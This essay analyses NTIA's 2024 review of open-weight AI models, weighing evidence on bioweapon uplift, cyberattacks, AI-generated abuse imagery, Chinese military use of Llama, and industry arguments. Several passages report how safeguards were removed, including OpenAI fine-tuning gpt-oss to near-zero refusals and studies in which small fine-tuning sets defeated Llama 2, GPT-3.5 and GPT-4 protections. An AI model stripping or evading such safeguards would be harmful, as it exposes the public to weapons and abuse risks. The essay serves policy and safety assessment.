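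The two trials are compatible, because someone can find the right answer to a difficult biology question and still fail in the lab, where much of the skill is manual. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Neither trial focused on this group.

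Almost all of this evidence concerns biology, although NTIA's statement covered all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. NTIA recommended that future research treat the four risks separately. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a randomised trial across all four areas, with 527 red teams and 67 subject experts, who did not know what each team had used. Overall uplift was below the study's threshold for concern, but uplift for radiological weapons was slightly above it. Biological weapons gave the least cause for concern. A result below the threshold still allows for some uplift, so even this relatively reassuring trial does not support NTIA's claim that there was none.

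### Developers' safeguards and worst-case tests

AI companies' own findings have also changed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* compares earlier studies, including a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift from Claude 3, even from a version trained to be helpful without the usual restrictions. It gives uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. Zhang and colleagues reported that Anthropic's trials with novices showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons and contributed to the company's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also warned that earlier uplift studies had been extremely small, some with eight to ten participants.

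OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, the level it reserves for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Such a decision may be a precaution, so it does not prove that novices could succeed, and it is not evidence that anyone has tried. But it shows that OpenAI was no longer willing to assume, as NTIA had in 2024, that its models added nothing.

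Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent are closed models, but gpt-oss is open-weight, so OpenAI would not be able to monitor or block its misuse. Before its release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch.

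The researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser better. This partly addressed Johns Hopkins's complaint that nobody had tested language models deliberately trained on relevant data.

The altered gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 below its High level. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's safety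 advisory group reviewed the tests and placed even the altered model below the High level.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models. They had not fine-tuned the other open models in the same way, and they acknowledged that this understated what those models could do. The comparison therefore probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. It also did not show how dangerous the existing models might be if an attacker fine-tuned them.

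This was a much more relevant test of open weights than RAND's because it dealt directly with the removal of safeguards. But OpenAI was testing its own product before deciding whether to release it. It also measured the model's answers to questions, not whether novices with the altered model could do more than novices without it, even though OpenAI's definition of High capability depends on that comparison.

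The trials with people do not isolate what open weights add, because Hong and colleagues used only closed models and Zhang and colleagues relied largely on them. The results probably still matter for open weights. If open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated, then by late 2026 people could download models about as capable as those the novices used in mid-2025.

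The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial closer to the marginal risk test. The trial was meant to help judge how much risk releasing Beam would add. It compared how much a pre-launch version of Beam and another model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial was small and covered only one pathogen, and its result was not statistically significant. The report treats it as one piece of evidence among several in assessing the release.

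## Documented misuse in cyberattacks, abuse images and military research

By July 2024 there was evidence of how people had actually misused open-weight models, in addition to trials and safety tests of what they could do with them. NTIA found that abusers were already using these models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It also cited a cyberattack in which criminals had apparently used Meta's Llama 2. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had also adapted an early Llama model by then, though Reuters did not report this until November. The record therefore contains plenty of lesser misuse but no catastrophes.

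### Sexual abuse images

The review's firmest finding of harm concerned child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery, NTIA's term for sexual pictures of real people who never agreed to them. NTIA wrote that models with widely available weights "are already used today" to produce both. Some of the pictures show invented people, while others show real people who have often never shared a nude image of themselves.

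Before AI image generators spread, synthetic CSAM was mostly unrealistic, such as drawings in the style of anime, and making a convincing fake nude of a real person took a lot of time and skill with photo-editing software. Open models removed most of that effort, and developers used them to build "nudifying" apps. NTIA gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator whose training data turned out to include known abuse images. The model could produce CSAM directly, and developers had put fine-tuned versions of it into apps.

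The people who made the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024 used a closed model, and NTIA accepted that the threat was not unique to open models. It still found that open models brought "an increase in marginal risk" over both closed models and existing technology, mainly because the speed and volume of production could overwhelm the moderators and police who handle reports of abuse. The supporting endnote cites Kapoor and colleagues only on intimate imagery, but their paper also gave its top rating to the evidence on child abuse images.

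In its comment on the review, the organisation Thorn told NTIA that offenders were already turning harmless photographs of children into sexual images and using them for extortion, and that children were using such images to bully one another. NTIA added that fake sexual images could discredit women leaders, journalists and human rights defenders.

### Why this did not lead to restrictions

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the ten billion that NTIA took as the executive order's minimum. The largest version, Stable Diffusion XL, has only about three billion, and NTIA knew of no open text-to-image model above the threshold. A restriction on dual-use foundation models would therefore have missed the image generators that abusers were using. In its list of arguments against restrictions, NTIA itself warned that poorly scoped rules might leave key risks untouched,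 and gave abuse images as an example.

This is a good objection to a size threshold, but not to restrictions in general. To cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, the government would have had to lower the minimum by a factor of about twelve, which would also have covered small language models such as Llama 3 8B. It could instead have asked for powers over models of any size that people build or adapt for abuse. Britain has since made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate abuse material, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). Such a law can cover a small model that someone has altered to generate this material, but it does less about the general-purpose generator they started from, and campaigners consider it insufficient.

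The weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were already public, which was an obstacle in addition to the size threshold. NTIA also noted that the harm depends partly on how well platforms stop the images from spreading, which is a reason to act against distribution as well as models.

At the end of its review of risks and benefits, NTIA asked how to weigh abuse images against considerations such as safety research and cyber defence, but it did not answer the question. It had explained that its discussion of social harms extrapolated from models too small to fall within the order. The review's strongest evidence of marginal harm therefore indicated only what larger models might do, and it had little influence on the recommendation about them.

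### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that monitors child sexual abuse material worldwide, found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Videos accounted for all of the growth, rising from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 (IWF, *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*, 2026). Of the 2025 videos, 65% fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

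If the IWF counted both years in the same way, the number of still images must therefore have fallen from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,500 in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it had found in all of 2025. Because 2025 was a low year for images, this comparison makes the trend look steeper than it is. The monthly rate in the first half of 2026 was 2.8 times that of 2025, but only about 1.8 times that of 2024. That is still a large increase, and it does not include videos.

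Pandey reported that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the IWF recorded age and gender. The IWF said some of the material showed children under two.

Children are also reporting more fake images. Report Remove, a British service that helps keep sexual images of children from circulating, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked the picture, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The figures come from the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, which notes that people may have made some of the images with ordinary editing software.

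These totals are poor measures of what open weights add. They cover AI-generated material from any source, so they cannot show how much of the growth came from open-weight models rather than closed ones. They also count only what the IWF found or children reported, and the IWF may find more because its analysts search harder or know better where to look. NTIA based its 2024 finding of marginal risk on direct comparisons between open models, closed models and older tools. The new counts show that the problem has grown since then, but finding out whether the marginal risk has too would require repeating those comparisons.

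The IWF wants laws requiring technology companies to build AI systems that nobody can use to produce such material. The IWF said that 82% of British adults in a poll published with its March figures agreed that the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Developers of open-weight models would find such a requirement much harder to meet than developers of closed ones.

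### One cyberattack, described in two ways

NTIA named only one real cyberattack involving an open-weight model, and described it inconsistently. In the main text, it wrote that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers to illicitly download employees' login credentials. In an endnote to the same page, it wrote that the model "has already helped" attackers to design tools for doing so. Both statements cite the same article from the technology site ZDNET, rather than the security firm whose findings the article reported.

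CrowdStrike reported that a criminal group called Scattered Spider had used Llama 2 to write scripts for a Microsoft automation program, according to ZDNET's *Cybercriminals are using Meta's Llama 2 AI, according to CrowdStrike* (2024). The group then used the program to download the login credentials of employees at a North American financial services company. The article called such uses of generative AI "fledgling steps".

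ZDNET's subheading, which malware.news reproduced, says only that parts of the code match the style of a language model's output. This suggests that CrowdStrike inferred the use of AI from the code rather than observing it directly. Style can be a reasonable clue that a language model wrote a script, but it is weak evidence of which one. CrowdStrike may have had other grounds for naming Llama 2. On the available evidence, "may have helped" is the better wording.

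Even if Scattered Spider did use Llama 2, the case provides little evidence about marginal risk. The attackers used short programs to help steal credentials from one company, and a closed model or a competent programmer could perhaps have written those programs just as well. When CrowdStrike (2024) announced its report, it listed the use of generative AI to make attacks easier and more sophisticated among the threats "on the horizon for 2024", rather than treating AI-assisted hacking as an established danger.

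NTIA was similarly cautious about cyberattacks in general. It cited a January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expected that finding and exploiting software flaws would keep relying on human expertise in the near term. The centre therefore expected any limited help from AI to go to already capable attackers. It saw a realistic possibility that shortages of expertise, equipment, time and money would matter less as better models spread. NTIA thought open weights might help attackers most with phishing and other ways of deceiving people, at least at first. It added that many hackers might not rebuild their methods around AI if their existing tools worked.

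### Criminal hacking since the review

Criminals have used open-weight models. *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, by security researchers at Cisco Talos, describes "uncensored" models, which answer requests that ordinary chatbots refuse, as easy to find. Its examples include a version of Llama 2 and WhiteRabbitNeo, which it calls popular among cybercriminals. WhiteRabbitNeo is marketed to security teams for both attack and defence. Uncensored models can be cheap to make. NTIA had cited research in which removing the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 cost less than $200 and the model kept its performance.

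Cisco Talos also noted a drawback for criminals, who have to run these models on their own machines and need more powerful hardware for the larger models that generally give better results. The research documents a general practice and does not trace a particular attack to a particular model. It is good evidence that open weights give criminals a tool that does not refuse requests, but it does not show how much damage they have done with it.

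CrowdStrike's later reports describe a steady rise in hackers' use of AI of all kinds. In a summary of its 2025 findings, *How adversaries are using GenAI for information and computer network operations*, the firm called this use "largely iterative and experimental", though it had found several startling examples. By August 2026, hackers working for states and criminal groups were "commonly using AI", according to *AI now ‘embedded’ within the cyber adversary ecosystem* (2026), Cyber Daily's article on the firm's newest report. They used it to develop resources and break into systems, and also tried to gain access to AI models.

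These categories describe what attackers do with AI and do not separate open-weight models from closed ones. The trend weakens NTIA's suggestion that hackers might not bother with AI, but it does not show whether unrestricted access to weights is responsible. Restrictions on open weights would accomplish little if attackers get most of their help from closed services, but they might matter a great deal if attackers turn to open models whenever a closed service refuses or bans them.

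The closed-model cases in the review are better documented than the Llama 2 case. NTIA took OpenAI's account of state-linked hackers using ChatGPT as a sign that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. It also cited early research in which closed models hacked websites without human guidance, a more advanced ability than anyone had attributed to Llama 2 in the Scattered Spider case. The public evidence of AI-assisted hacking in 2024 therefore did not show that open weights were the greater danger. But the comparison somewhat favours open models, because their misuse is harder to detect.

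### Military research in China

NTIA worried that "countries of concern" would use American open-weight models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. At the time, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. A foreign developer could therefore skip the cost of training a model and spend the money on adapting an American one. Its government would need fewer advanced chips, which would weaken the effect of American export controls on those chips. Military users could also run the models in places with poor network connections.

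NTIA mentioned possible uses such as recognising targets, simulating combat and coordinating drone swarms, and wrote that some foreign actors were "already experimenting" with military and intelligence applications. It had learned from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that leading Chinese laboratories had applied the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to their own models. But NTIA called the marginal risk unknown. It could not tell how much American open weights contributed to military research in these countries, or how much they could have achieved with their own models.

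Three months later, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, on a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had built a chatbot called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it further for conversation and question-answering on military subjects. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and to inform operational decisions. They wrote that it might later also help with strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

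The paper dates from June 2024, the month before NTIA published its report, so one of the most important cases of military use was already in print during the review but had not yet reached the news. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, told Pomfret and Pang that it was the first "substantial evidence" of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models for military purposes.

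There is some doubt about which Llama model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang called it Llama 2 13B, while The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* called it Llama-13B, without a version number. By either account, it exceeded NTIA's minimum of ten billion parameters, unlike the image generators, but size alone did not make it a dual-use foundation model under the order.

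Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. Its developers said that it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured performance or say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that it achieved much, because the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records. She called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) used to train most large models. The comparison is not quite fair, because developers commonly fine-tune a model on far less data than they first trained it on, and ChatBIT's developers could build on Llama's existing training.

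Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta's terms forbade military uses, espionage and weapons development. But Pomfret and Pang pointed out that the company had few ways of enforcing them because the models were public.

Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the United States has linked to the PLA, also described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another Chinese paper, from June 2024, described using Llama to process large amounts of data for the police. Pomfret and Pang reported both cases. They also quoted William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thought Chinese and American scientists worked together too closely for the United States to keep China "out of the cookie jar".

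These cases confirm NTIA's concern that foreign military researchers would use American weights, but they do not show that the weights gave China a military advantage it would otherwise have lacked. Chinese developers have since caught up, with open-weight models that roughly matched gpt-oss in OpenAI's biology tests. A Chinese military laboratory can now use a capable domestic model, so a ban on American releases would deny it less than it would have in 2024.

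### Political deepfakes

NTIA's evidence on political deepfakes was mixed. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary, but the makers of the recording had used a closed voice-cloning model. In India, campaigners for Prime Minister Narendra Modi's re-election, as well as other politicians, used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name. Critics feared that people would not be able to tell the fakes from real footage. NTIA noted that, according to at least some accounts after the election, this fear "failed to materialize", and that AI had helped politicians reach voters in India's 22 official languages.

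NTIA began its discussion of the subject by stating that open models had introduced marginal risk to democratic processes. It ended by saying that current dual-use models with open weights "may not substantially exacerbate" the problem, since people could already make deepfakes with closed models. Both statements can be true if the added risk is small, or if it came from smaller open models, which made up most of those capable of producing political deepfakes.

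NTIA was also unsure whether open models made disinformation more dangerous. It found that people were already using the models to produce disinformation, but some researchers argued that the difficult part of a campaign is getting people to see the material, and that making false stories easier to write does not solve that problem. Deepfakes can also make people doubt genuine recordings, and NTIA thought that this could undermine democracy even if few people believed any particular fake.

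### Whether any case was catastrophic

None of these cases meets the definition of catastrophic misuse. The Llama 2 attack affected one known company, and nobody has shown that ChatBIT went into service or contributed to an attack. The deepfakes were meant to influence voters but had no demonstrated effect on the result of an election.

AI-generated sexual abuse images are the hardest misuse to dismiss. They have harmed many people, their number is rising, and NTIA found that open weights made the problem worse. They fall outside the definition of catastrophic misuse because the harm is spread over many separate victims and does not involve mass deaths or a national emergency. Citing the lack of a catastrophe as evidence that open models are harmless therefore excludes this harm by definition.

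Terrorists' reported use of AI comes closest to what the definition describes, but none of the reports attributes a mass-casualty attack to an open-weight model.

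## How companies and advocates argued from the lack of evidence

By March 2024, when NTIA's consultation closed, people were already using open models to make abuse images, but nobody had traced a catastrophe to one. Most opponents of restrictions did not base their case on this contrast. Meta (2024), GitHub (2024) and Hugging Face (2024) hardly mentioned the lack of a catastrophe in their comments to NTIA, and it played little part in *NTIA's Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), submitted by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Opponents usually argued that research had not shown that open weights added enough risk to justify restrictions. Some also appealed to the history of open-source software and encryption, or warned that restrictions would hold back the research needed to settle the question.

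### Who made the case

Three of these four organisations depend on open models in some way. Meta publishes the Llama models, while GitHub and Hugging Face run the sites where developers share models and code. The table shows what each of the four had at stake and whether it accepted that later evidence could justify limits.

| Organisation | Interest in open models | Position on later limits |
|---|---|---|
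| Meta | Develops and publishes them | Some models should stay closed, but developers should decide which |
| GitHub | Hosts them for more than 100 million developers | Testing may yield evidence that warrants further measures |
| Hugging Face | Hosts models and datasets | Models trained on material such as malware may need different release conditions |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Non-profit with no models to sell | Broad limits need clearer evidence first, and must respect the First Amendment |

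None of them claimed that every model would always be safe to publish. They disagreed mainly about who should decide which models were safe. GitHub wanted government bodies to publish guidance on which capabilities "may weigh against open release", while Meta wanted developers, including itself, to keep making that judgement.

Two days before the deadline, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other civil society groups and academics sent a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. According to the Center's summary, the letter warned that broad regulation of open models "based on speculative risks" could sacrifice substantial benefits, leave critical safety problems under-addressed and undermine democratic values. Calling a risk "speculative" is reassuring only if it means the risk is unlikely, and in early 2024 it was often more accurate to say that nobody had measured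 the risk.

The Open Technology Institute (OTI), a part of the think tank New America that promotes open and secure digital technology, also filed comments. OTI (2024) focused more on NTIA's questions about definitions, risks, benefits, technical safety and future planning than on its question about regulation.

### No proof of added risk

GitHub made the argument most briefly, writing that the available evidence of marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions". It limited this claim to "today" and, in its conclusion, to "current AI model paradigms". It also accepted that open models add some risk, because people whom a closed service would block or detect might use an open model instead. Open weights could make more difference to smaller groups and individuals than to governments, because governments can build powerful models of their own and the others may not be able to.

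GitHub also said that evidence was scarce because methods for testing the dangers that worried the government were not public. Leading developers had published some of their tests, but not the ones they used to argue that open models might need restricting. This is a fair complaint against people who asked for restrictions without showing their evidence. But it also weakens GitHub's own argument, because outside researchers could hardly have found a danger they had no way to test for. GitHub wanted publicly available tests and government statistics on crimes committed with AI. It also wanted AI incident databases to record which model was involved.

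The Center for Democracy & Technology made the same case at greater length. It argued that officials should not intervene aggressively without identifying a specific risk, because they might otherwise limit civil liberties or scientific progress arbitrarily. By that standard, it wrote, the case for a substantial marginal risk from "existing or imminent" open models "has not yet been adequately made". It said the possible dangers deserved serious attention and that more research should come before broad restrictions.

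On weapons, it treated a lack of evidence as reassurance. For biological weapons, it relied on the RAND and OpenAI experiments, which were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from chatbots. It then fairly noted that nobody had published comparable research on chemical or nuclear weapons, so there was no public evidence of marginal risk in those areas. But it also said it was "reasonable to assume" that tests there would give similar results. A lack of studies cannot support that prediction, and the large trial of 2026 found that uplift did differ between types of weapon.

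It came closest to arguing from recorded misuse in its discussion of cyberattacks. It cited a report in which Microsoft and OpenAI said they had not yet seen any particularly novel attack techniques and that attackers were using AI as another productivity tool. However, the companies had studied language models that they monitored, so their findings provide little evidence about open weights.

The Center for Democracy & Technology had stronger evidence on safeguards. Researchers had largely undone the safeguards of both the open-weight Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning them on fewer than 100 harmful examples. In another study, 340 examples were enough to defeat GPT-4's safeguards 95% of the time. The center concluded that fragile safeguards might not be an important difference between open and closed models.

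But in its own examples, the companies could respond after their tools were misused. Microsoft tightened its filters after people used its image generator to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift, and ElevenLabs blocked the user who had cloned Joe Biden's voice. The centre acknowledged that the publisher of an open model can do neither.

It also acknowledged that abuse images, disinformation and fraud were "not speculative", but largely left them aside because others were already debating them. It suggested that large open models might add little to what small, specialised ones could already produce. This could be true, but it is an argument about where to intervene. It offers little reassurance about open weights as a whole, since the small models are open too.

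Hugging Face was more direct about this harm, calling non-consensual intimate imagery the "most serious and pressing risk factor" of new foundation models. It also described when an open-weight model could be riskier than a closed one:

- Misusers need to fine-tune the model in ways that the closed service does not allow.
- Software can easily recognise the harmful content, so the closed service could block it.
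- The closed service's safeguards withstand basic attempts to get round them.

Hugging Face added these to more general conditions, such as whether the model makes an attack cheaper or possible in a new way. Researchers can use the list to check each condition for a particular harm, and it explains why the answer varies between harms. For example, a closed service can fairly easily detect a request for a nude picture of a named person, but it often cannot determine whether someone wants code for attack or defence.

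### Meta's case

Meta had the most direct commercial interest, and its submission covered the widest range of topics, from national security to software licensing. In it, Meta adopted the marginal risk test from Kapoor and colleagues.

Meta used phishing as its example when comparing language models with older technology. Criminals can write deceptive emails without a language model, and an email does harm only if the recipient acts on it. Language models are also good at detecting such messages. Meta therefore favoured measures such as stronger authentication, which work however the attacker wrote the email. This reasoning is sound for phishing, which is one of the easier cases for an open developer to defend. Meta mentioned child sexual exploitation only in a list of subjects that researchers should develop tests for, although Kapoor and colleagues had found the most complete evidence of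 marginal risk in that area.

Meta argued that keeping weights private creates an "illusion of security", because thieves or employees can leak the weights and users can get past an online service's safeguards. It also argued that if a closed model leaks, only its developer knows enough about it to limit the damage, whereas outsiders have already studied an open model. These are good reasons not to treat closed models as safe, but open and closed models are not equivalent, because publishing weights gives them to everyone, while a closed model's weights may never leak.

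Meta came closest to making a claim about its own record when it said that its open releases had helped developers build safer systems "instead of creating more new risks than benefits". For example, it said researchers had found ways to make its BlenderBot 2 chatbot remember misinformation, and Meta had made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. It also said that after it released Llama 2, developers reported bugs and suggested improvements, which influenced its later work.

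These examples support the claim that outside scrutiny improves models, but they don't show how much misuse openness allows. A developer hears much less from people who misuse a model on their own computers than from people who report bugs. Meta thought that hostile states and other groups were likely to use both open weights and closed models for their own purposes. It also knew of no technical way to regain control of published weights that would work against a determined and well-resourced actor. The Chinese paper on ChatBIT, the military chatbot based on a Llama model, appeared three months later.

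When NTIA asked which risks were the most severe and which the most likely, Meta answered that the most severe risk was the United States restricting open models while other countries kept investing in them. It said American companies would then lose their lead, and developers around the world might build on models that did not reflect American values. That is a serious concern for policymakers, but Meta did not rank any of the dangers of open weights, which NTIA had asked about.

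More than 350 people had probed Meta's Llama 2 for weaknesses, and the company had tested whether the model could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. But Meta said that experts had not agreed on how to measure certain risks, and that it was therefore "premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks". It wanted the government to fund the development of common standards first.

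Meta wanted restrictions to wait for evidence, and compulsory testing to wait for agreement on methods. Delaying compulsory testing had some merit, since a bad test could mislead everyone. But until methods were agreed, the government would depend for evidence on whatever tests developers chose to run and disclose.

Meta required less evidence of harm when it decided which of its own models to withhold. It limited access to Audiobox, a model that generates sound, over concerns that such tools could be used to impersonate people's voices, without waiting for evidence that anyone had been harmed. It also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta could reply that withholding its own product requires less proof because it affects far fewer people than a law that binds every developer. Even so, its practice is hard to reconcile with the idea that possible harms are too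 speculative to act on.

Meta also predicted that open models would match and exceed closed ones, and said there was "no empirical evidence or reason to believe otherwise". Meta meant this as an argument against relying on secrecy, but the prediction undermines another part of its submission. If an open model overtakes every closed one, its developer can no longer say that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. In 2026 the leading open models still trailed the best closed ones by some months, so Meta's prediction had not come true at the frontier.

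### Lessons from software and encryption

Opponents of restrictions cited open-source software as a precedent. Its developers publish the code for anyone to reuse, and much of the digital economy now depends on it. GitHub reported that 96% of software contains open-source components. Both GitHub and Hugging Face cited a study that estimated the value of open source to its users at $8.8 trillion. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, called such software "a global public good". The Center for Democracy & Technology listed products built on open code, including Android phones and the encryption in WhatsApp.

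The figures show how much people can gain when developers share their work, but they do not measure misuse. A technology can be very valuable and still give attackers dangerous new abilities.

The security argument for open source also applies only partly to AI. When many people can read a program, they find and repair its flaws, and users install the corrected version. The Center for Democracy & Technology explained that this might fail for AI because nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads code, and because the flaw is often a harmful ability that an attacker wants. That attacker has reason to keep using the old model instead of the corrected one. Meta likewise conceded that the developer of an open model, unlike the makers of ordinary software, cannot issue patches.

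Meta drew a lesson from the export controls that the United States once imposed on certain kinds of encryption in early web browsers. It called such limits counterproductive and noted that the government had rolled many of them back as it came to prefer open tools.

The encryption case is good evidence that a government can struggle to contain software that people elsewhere can write. It is weaker evidence about danger, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while the worry about AI models is that they might help someone attack others. Whether controls would fail in the same way depends partly on how many developers can build the technology. In 2024 far fewer organisations could train a leading AI model than could write an encryption program, though several outside the United States could already train one.

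Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face did not argue that earlier warnings about released models had proved wrong. The obvious example would have been GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because of worries about misuse. Hugging Face mentioned this release only to show that closed weights often become public later. GitHub came closer to the opposite view when it looked back at image generators. It said it was unclear, even in hindsight, whether the newer technique behind them had crossed an important threshold, since developers had openly published an older technique for years. It suggested that developers consider releasing future models that might represent a similar leap in stages, to learn more before publishing the weights.

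The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that earlier papers predicting AI-assisted bioterrorism often cited one another, or cited sources that did not support their claims. Those predictions may still come true, even if they were badly supported. The centre's own statements about what had not yet happened could also become outdated quickly. In March it had seen no major Chinese open model that used Llama 2's weights. ChatBIT, which followed in June, was built on Llama weights, though it was not a major model.

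### How restrictions could limit research

Some submissions argued that restricting open weights would make the evidence harder to collect. Hugging Face explained most fully why researchers need the weights. To find out whether a model has memorised private data, or whether developers accidentally trained it on the test questions, researchers may need to examine internal values that an online service does not reveal. Developing new tests also requires many repeated runs, which are cheaper on a model that researchers control. The company behind a closed service can also change the model at any time, after which nobody can repeat an earlier experiment.

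Hugging Face added that developers are poor judges of their own products because commercial pressure can lead them to play down a model's faults unintentionally, which is a strong reason to want independent tests. The Center for Democracy & Technology gave examples of how a lack of open access had hindered research. Researchers studying prejudice against speakers of African American English could not run all their tests on GPT-4, and more than 300 researchers had signed a letter complaining that AI companies suspended the accounts of some people who examined their models. By contrast, researchers had used Vicuna, an open model based on Llama, to find attacks that they could then try on GPT-4.

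EleutherAI, an open research group, told NTIA that access to a model and its training data lets people look for signs that the model is unsafe for a particular use, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. MLCommons, which develops benchmarks, recommended standardised tests for both open and closed models. Meta said that restrictions would curtail the government's own work on common safety standards, but did not explain how.

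The argument is stronger against a ban on all capable models than against a limit on a few unusually dangerous releases, because under a limit researchers would still have the weights already in circulation. They would lose the chance to study the newest abilities in the open, which may matter most, but developers could give them access without publishing the weights. Hugging Face itself described sites that approve each user individually, and secure computing environments where researchers can examine a model without taking a copy. It warned that these environments are expensive to run. They also work only if the developer does not choose which researchers get access.

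GitHub's proposals for crime statistics and better incident records were more relevant than access to weights for learning what people do with a model after downloading it. More laboratory research would not necessarily reveal this.

### What NTIA accepted and what it declined

In its July report, NTIA required "significant evidence of risk" before any restriction on access, which is close to the standard that the Center for Democracy & Technology and GitHub had proposed in their submissions. It also adopted the submissions' argument about research as its main reason for leaving weights available in the meantime.

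On one point, NTIA made a stronger claim than the opponents of restrictions. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote that nobody had "clearly demonstrated" a marginal risk from models that might help people build weapons of mass destruction, while NTIA wrote that no current model offered any uplift on such tasks.

NTIA was more cautious on other points. Meta thought that responsible open releases reduced the overall risks of foundation models, but NTIA would not say whether open weights did more good than harm. NTIA found that open weights had added to the problem of abuse images, while the Center for Democracy & Technology had been unsure of the marginal risk. NTIA also rejected Meta's request to keep the decision about each release. It wanted the government to define thresholds and retain the option of restricting models that crossed them.

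The most important difference between the submissions and NTIA was what they concluded from the same shortage of evidence. The submissions generally argued that because the risks had not been shown, the models should not be restricted. NTIA agreed for the present but added that the evidence could not establish that restrictions would never be appropriate. GitHub's position was the closest to NTIA's, because it limited its conclusion to current models and expected further testing to inform policy. The joint letter's description of the risks as speculative, at least as the Center for Democracy & Technology summarised it, was further from NTIA's position.

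### The response on publication day

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had also submitted comments to the consultation (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024, *Comments of Public Knowledge*). When NTIA published its report on 30 July, the group welcomed it and said that many of the justifications for restricting open models lacked concrete evidence. This was a fair description of the research, and the word "many" allows for the better evidence on abuse images.

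Public Knowledge left out the possibility of later restrictions and described monitoring as something the government would do "without restricting" publication. But NTIA wanted monitoring partly so that officials would know when to impose restrictions.

In its full report, NTIA put off the decision on whether to restrict open-weight models and asked for the means to make it later. But someone who read only the summaries, including NTIA's own press release, could reasonably have concluded that the government had examined the case for restrictions and rejected it.

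## Critics' replies and what an empty record can prove

Some respondents to NTIA's questions in March 2024 thought waiting for evidence of harm was a mistake. Several did not ask for immediate restrictions, but they pointed out that developers cannot see how people misuse an open-weight model, that experience with existing models is a poor guide to future ones, and that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release. The models had also been public for only a short time, so even a complete record of misuse would have revealed little about rare disasters.

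### Misuse that developers cannot see

The state-linked hackers whom OpenAI disrupted were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Microsoft helped find them. OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that disrupting them "would not have been possible" if the weights had been public. If a group had run Llama 2 on its own hardware, Meta would have had no record of it. There may therefore be few reported attacks with open models partly because few people are in a position to report them.

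NTIA replied that these hackers had used closed models although open ones existed. That is a fair point about what attackers prefer, but it does not answer the objection about visibility. OpenAI could find only the hackers who used its own services and would have missed any who chose an open model, so its cases cannot show what share of hackers preferred closed models.

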